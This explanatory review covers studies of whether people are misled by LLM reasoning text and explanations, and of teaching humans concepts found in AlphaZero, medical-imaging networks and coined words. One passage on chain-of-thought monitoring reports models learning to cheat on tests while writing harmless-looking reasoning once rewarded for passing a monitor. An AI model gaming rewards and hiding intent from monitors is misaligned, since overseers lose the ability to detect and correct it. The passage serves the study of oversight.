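People often read a model's reasoning to decide whether to accept its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this decision using science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter but probably not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

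The paper defines false trust as the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

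In the paper's table, reasoning text raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This does not support the abstract's claim that reasoning text makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. By the paper's measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and showing both sides lowered it by about seven. But each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger test. It is safer to conclude that reasoning text did not help people reject wrong answers, since they still accepted more than half of them.

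More worryingly, in 83.0% of cases participants said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. Yet a different model had written those arguments afterwards to justify an answer it was given. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning text helpful and 35.6% when they did not, although only half of all the answers were right. Their judgements were more accurate when they did not find the text helpful (66.7% against 55.8%).

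### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 people saw one picture and scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

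| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most contradictions and invented details but missed most omissions, which are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). But average trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, so Park and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that people often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

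Tone also mattered. Words such as "clearly" and "definitely" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% but had almost no effect on trust. If half of readers report an error when the tone is neutral, that reduction would lower the share to about 38%.

The layout of the reasoning can also affect how well people find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller questions answered in order. They inserted one error into some texts and asked 50 people to find it.

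| Format | Found the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Named as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |

Readers slightly preferred the planned format, although they were much worse at locating errors in it than in plain steps. The differences in false alarms and preference are less certain than this gap, because each reader judged each format only once in the error task and the preference gap of four percentage points is two people. Readers also agreed little about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

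*ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning text with two visual displays. The problems were easy. People judged the answers correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the displays. Some people became more doubtful after seeing the model check itself repeatedly. That doubt may be misplaced, since a self-check can be an empty phrase or catch a serious mistake.

### Why reasoning text can still be informative

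The case for trusting reasoning text is strongest on hard problems. If a model cannot work out an answer internally, it has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text becomes part of the computation. Barez and colleagues argue against treating the text as an explanation, but they accept that this can happen and recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

Reasoning text can also be useful without being complete. Someone who monitors a model for cheating needs only some sign of it, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the work. Barez and colleagues cite research by Baker and others in which reasoning text revealed such plans. But when the researchers rewarded models for reasoning that passed the monitor, the models learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking text. Reasoning text may therefore become less informative when models are trained to satisfy a monitor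 that reads it.

A further objection is that writing more tokens can help a model even if the tokens mean nothing. Barez and colleagues describe models that solved more problems when they could write filler, such as dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of reasoning may come from the extra computation and have little to do with what the words say.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five models the same reasoning text for questions about patients' clinical measurements, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. The models also converged on some of the same wrong answers, so the text influenced their errors too. These results show that reasoning text carries information other models can use, but not that it describes how the model that wrote it reached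 its answer.

In a follow-up, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated the reasoning from four of these set-ups. Reasoning that produced more agreement between models also tended to get better ratings, but four set-ups are too few to establish a trend.

Experiments on raw reasoning mostly use openly available models because, as Palod and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the deletion test on the raw reasoning of those companies' leading models. Lim and colleagues used GPT-5, but they prompted it to write out its steps and tested how well people could check them. We can learn little from their results about whether readers understand how GPT-5 uses its own reasoning.

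### What people infer from answers alone

People also form beliefs about a model just by seeing what it gets right and wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to form these beliefs the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

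Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates.

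BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's beliefs. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people infer a lot from failures on easy tasks.

These inferences can make a better model less useful. In an example adapted from the paper, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who correctly infers A's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user assumes that B is good at all mathematics and asks it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. B gets 200 of the 300 right, so its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for A.

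To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched eight models' results. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one and b for the person's belief, the score is

score = average of [ y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b) ] / average of [ y + α(1 − y) ]

Here α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who requires 99%. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. GPT-4 had the worst score at 99%, with 0.379 to Alpaca's 0.392.

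The paper concludes that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. The calculus example proves that this can happen, but the scores are weak evidence that it does. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how likely people think a model is to answer correctly the questions it in fact gets wrong. The figures imply that people would put that chance at a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with GPT-4 only one or two percentage points higher.

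The score also barely reflects how many questions each model gets wrong. Suppose GPT-4 fails 200 of 1,000 questions and Alpaca fails 600, and people wrongly expect success on 62% of GPT-4's failures and 61% of Alpaca's. They would be misled 124 times by GPT-4 and 366 times by Alpaca, yet GPT-4 would have the worse score. This part of the study used BERT to simulate people's beliefs, and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

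All eight models are long out of date, and people have had more time to learn what language models can do, so the ranking is no guide to current models. Any model can still mislead people if its strengths and weaknesses are not where they expect. Later work has looked at what might help people rely on the right answers. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanations were inconsistent.

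### The gap between a model's confidence and the reader's

A model can fluently state an answer to which it assigns only a 60% chance of being right. If its explanation leads a reader to think the chance is 85%, the confidence gap is 25 percentage points. Palod and colleagues report that Steyvers and others measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) and found that people overestimated models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations.

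Having models state their confidence may not solve this problem. Palod and colleagues also cite work by Xiong and others showing that models are often overconfident when asked to do this, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge. A reader who accepted the stated figure would therefore expect too many right answers.

Yunfeng Zhang and others studied AI-assisted decisions and found that showing people the system's confidence scores brought their trust closer to its actual reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. If a model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, that score is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it which three in ten answers are wrong.

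## Teaching people concepts that a model has and they lack

Saliency maps and reasoning text explain a model in terms that readers must already understand. If a model relies on a concept that people lack, such as whatever lets networks predict race from X-rays, a faithful explanation may be impossible until people learn that concept. Projects such as AligNet train models to match human judgements more closely, but a few researchers have instead tried to teach people to recognise what a model detects.

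### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to someone else, who can then use it to solve a task.

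AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that a list of numbers v can represent it. They looked for the simplest v that gives the preferred line a higher score:

minimise Σ |vᵢ| such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

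Here zₜ⁺ is the network's representation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its representation after t moves of a rejected line. The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the products. A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so in practice a program has to require some minimum gap between the two sides. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

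Suppose each representation has only three numbers. The preferred line gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and then (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), while the rejected line gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and then (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). The list v = (1, 0, 0) works because it picks out the first number, which is higher in the preferred line both times. The list (0, −1, 0) also works, because the second number is lower in the preferred line both times. One comparison isn't enough to tell which concept mattered, so the researchers compared each preferred line with many rejected ones. In the layer they mainly used, a representation has 16,384 unlabeled numbers.

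### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the candidate concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. To find complex concepts, the researchers started from positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

They then tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. The student chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

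To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each concept vector v from patterns in the network's representations of grandmaster games, and then from patterns in its representations of AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it with less error, however many patterns they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

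The novelty test is the weaker of the two. It shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but grandmasters may know ideas they rarely play. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably favoured those games in the comparison.

### What the grandmasters learned

According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

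| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line puts the bishop on the same square one move later, after using it to provoke a pawn advance that weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the sacrifice loses without that weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept but two of the four new ones.

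Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes with that split and average would have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

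The experiment also had no control group, so the players may have learned to look for unusual moves in general rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, much as the student network did. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

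The scores may also understate how much the grandmasters learned. According to the preprint, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

Even the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly. They summarise one as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but a player could not work out from that description what to do in a given position. The players learned from examples, and the moves they chose are the main evidence of what they learned.

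### Learning to see a signal in medical images

Networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. Eye specialists do not normally recognise this signal. Delavari and colleagues used visualisations of a network to look for features that might explain the signal, then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists (quoted in MindBlog's *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, 2023).

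Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts. After training, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. This is stronger evidence of learning than in the chess study, because more people took part and they started at chance. But the researchers chose what to teach after examining the network, so the ophthalmologists may have learned useful differences between male and female retinas without learning what the network uses.

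Radiologists who glimpse a mammogram for half a second can often sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. They can do this to some extent even when the image shows the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or was taken years before a tumour was visible. Researchers call this impression the gist of abnormality.

Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tested whether 15 people with no medical training could learn to recognise this gist. Over nine sessions, participants judged mammograms and were told only which category each belonged to, not where to look. The researchers measured performance by d′, which compares how often people call abnormal mammograms abnormal with how often they call normal ones abnormal. Someone who calls 69% of abnormal mammograms and 31% of normal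 ones abnormal has a d′ of about 1, and someone who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0.

After training, 12 of the 15 had a higher d′ for every category. Nine of them had also improved steadily during training, and these nine learned to detect abnormality even in mammograms without a visible lesion. But the researchers chose them partly because they had improved, so the result looks stronger than it would for people in general. A week later, much of the improvement was gone.

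A breast cancer network that Raat and colleagues tested on the same kinds of picture detected visible lesions but struggled with pictures that had none. The participants therefore did not learn a concept from the network. The experiment shows that people can learn a visual feature from labelled examples when nobody can describe it to them, and that they may need regular practice to keep recognising it.

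### New words for a model's concepts

People who have learned a concept still need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. Familiar words can mislead people. For example, researchers named a network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative the "sentiment neuron", which invites readers to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind readers that the two may differ.

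One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language could express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine, whereas a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat". That is a good reason to name a concept people already understand, but a name doesn't help them understand a new one. Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone can refer to a concept without knowing what it means.

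One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The training examples pair requests that contain the word with the kind of answer the word should produce.

Two of the three tests taught a human concept to Gemma, a small language model. In one, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 of its guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

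The third test worked in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly, then used the word in requests to see what Gemma treats as good. When they asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", the answers were effusive, and Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average. The answers to requests for "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2. A person could learn something about Gemma's ratings by reading these answers, but the researchers did not test whether anyone did.

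### When a model defines the word

Researchers can also ask a model to explain what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They asked Gemma about each word, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put the summary into a request in place of the word. If the summary captured the meaning, it should change Gemma's answers in the same way as the word did.

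The new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, and the summaries closed 83%. The summaries did not always work. For one word, which made Gemma use "like" more often, the summary closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

Gemma's synonyms were stranger. Those for a word that produced single-sentence answers included "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief", so a definition that works on a model still has to be tested on people.

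### Which features people can interpret without training

People may not need to be taught some of a model's features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues first separated the features, which often overlap within a network's units, using a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands, where each entry is meant to correspond to one feature.

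For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Training | Location score (chance is 50) | Confidence (1–5) |
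|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four more general models, both when clicking and when describing. For DINOv2's features, people had the lowest location score but the highest confidence, so they can feel that they understand a feature when they do not.

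The paper concludes that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but six models are too few to establish this. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy, on ImageNet and on a task of outlining objects, were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so more capable models could be harder to interpret. The results give no reason to expect that features become easier to understand as models improve.

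The best predictor of how easy a model was to understand was how concentrated a feature was within the picture (a correlation of 0.91 with the location score). Models that relied on the same regions as people were not noticeably easier to understand (a correlation of 0.14).

These scores measure what people learn from a few examples. They may underestimate how much people could learn with practice, since the ophthalmologists also began by scoring no better than chance.

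### Whether learners acquire the concept or a correlate

Someone who is taught a concept from examples may instead learn something that usually accompanies it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that identified sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78 from known measurements, including the paths of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. An ophthalmologist could therefore do well above chance using cues like these, even if the network relies on something else.

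As in the odd-one-out task, a learner can give the same answers as the network while using a different feature. If the two features lead to the same answer in 90 of 100 photographs, a useful test would consist mainly of photographs like the other ten. Researchers could select these from a large collection or create them by altering one feature at a time.

People can also pass a test by elimination. Colin and colleagues repeated an older test in which people choose which of two pictures activates a feature, but replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones. For one network, people still chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because they could use the remaining examples to rule out the wrong picture.

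In chess, a stricter test would mix the concept's puzzles with similar positions where the natural move is best. Players who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would get those positions wrong. The test would also include two groups of players, each taught a different concept, and give both groups puzzles on both concepts. If each group improved mainly on the concept it was taught, a general change in style could not explain the result.

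A person who is taught a model's concept may instead learn something that only correlates with it. How much this matters depends on what the person needs the concept for. A chess player who wins more games has gained something useful, even if the idea they learned differs from AlphaZero's. Someone who needs to predict when a medical network will fail has to know the feature the network actually uses, because that feature and its correlate may not occur together in a new group of patients.
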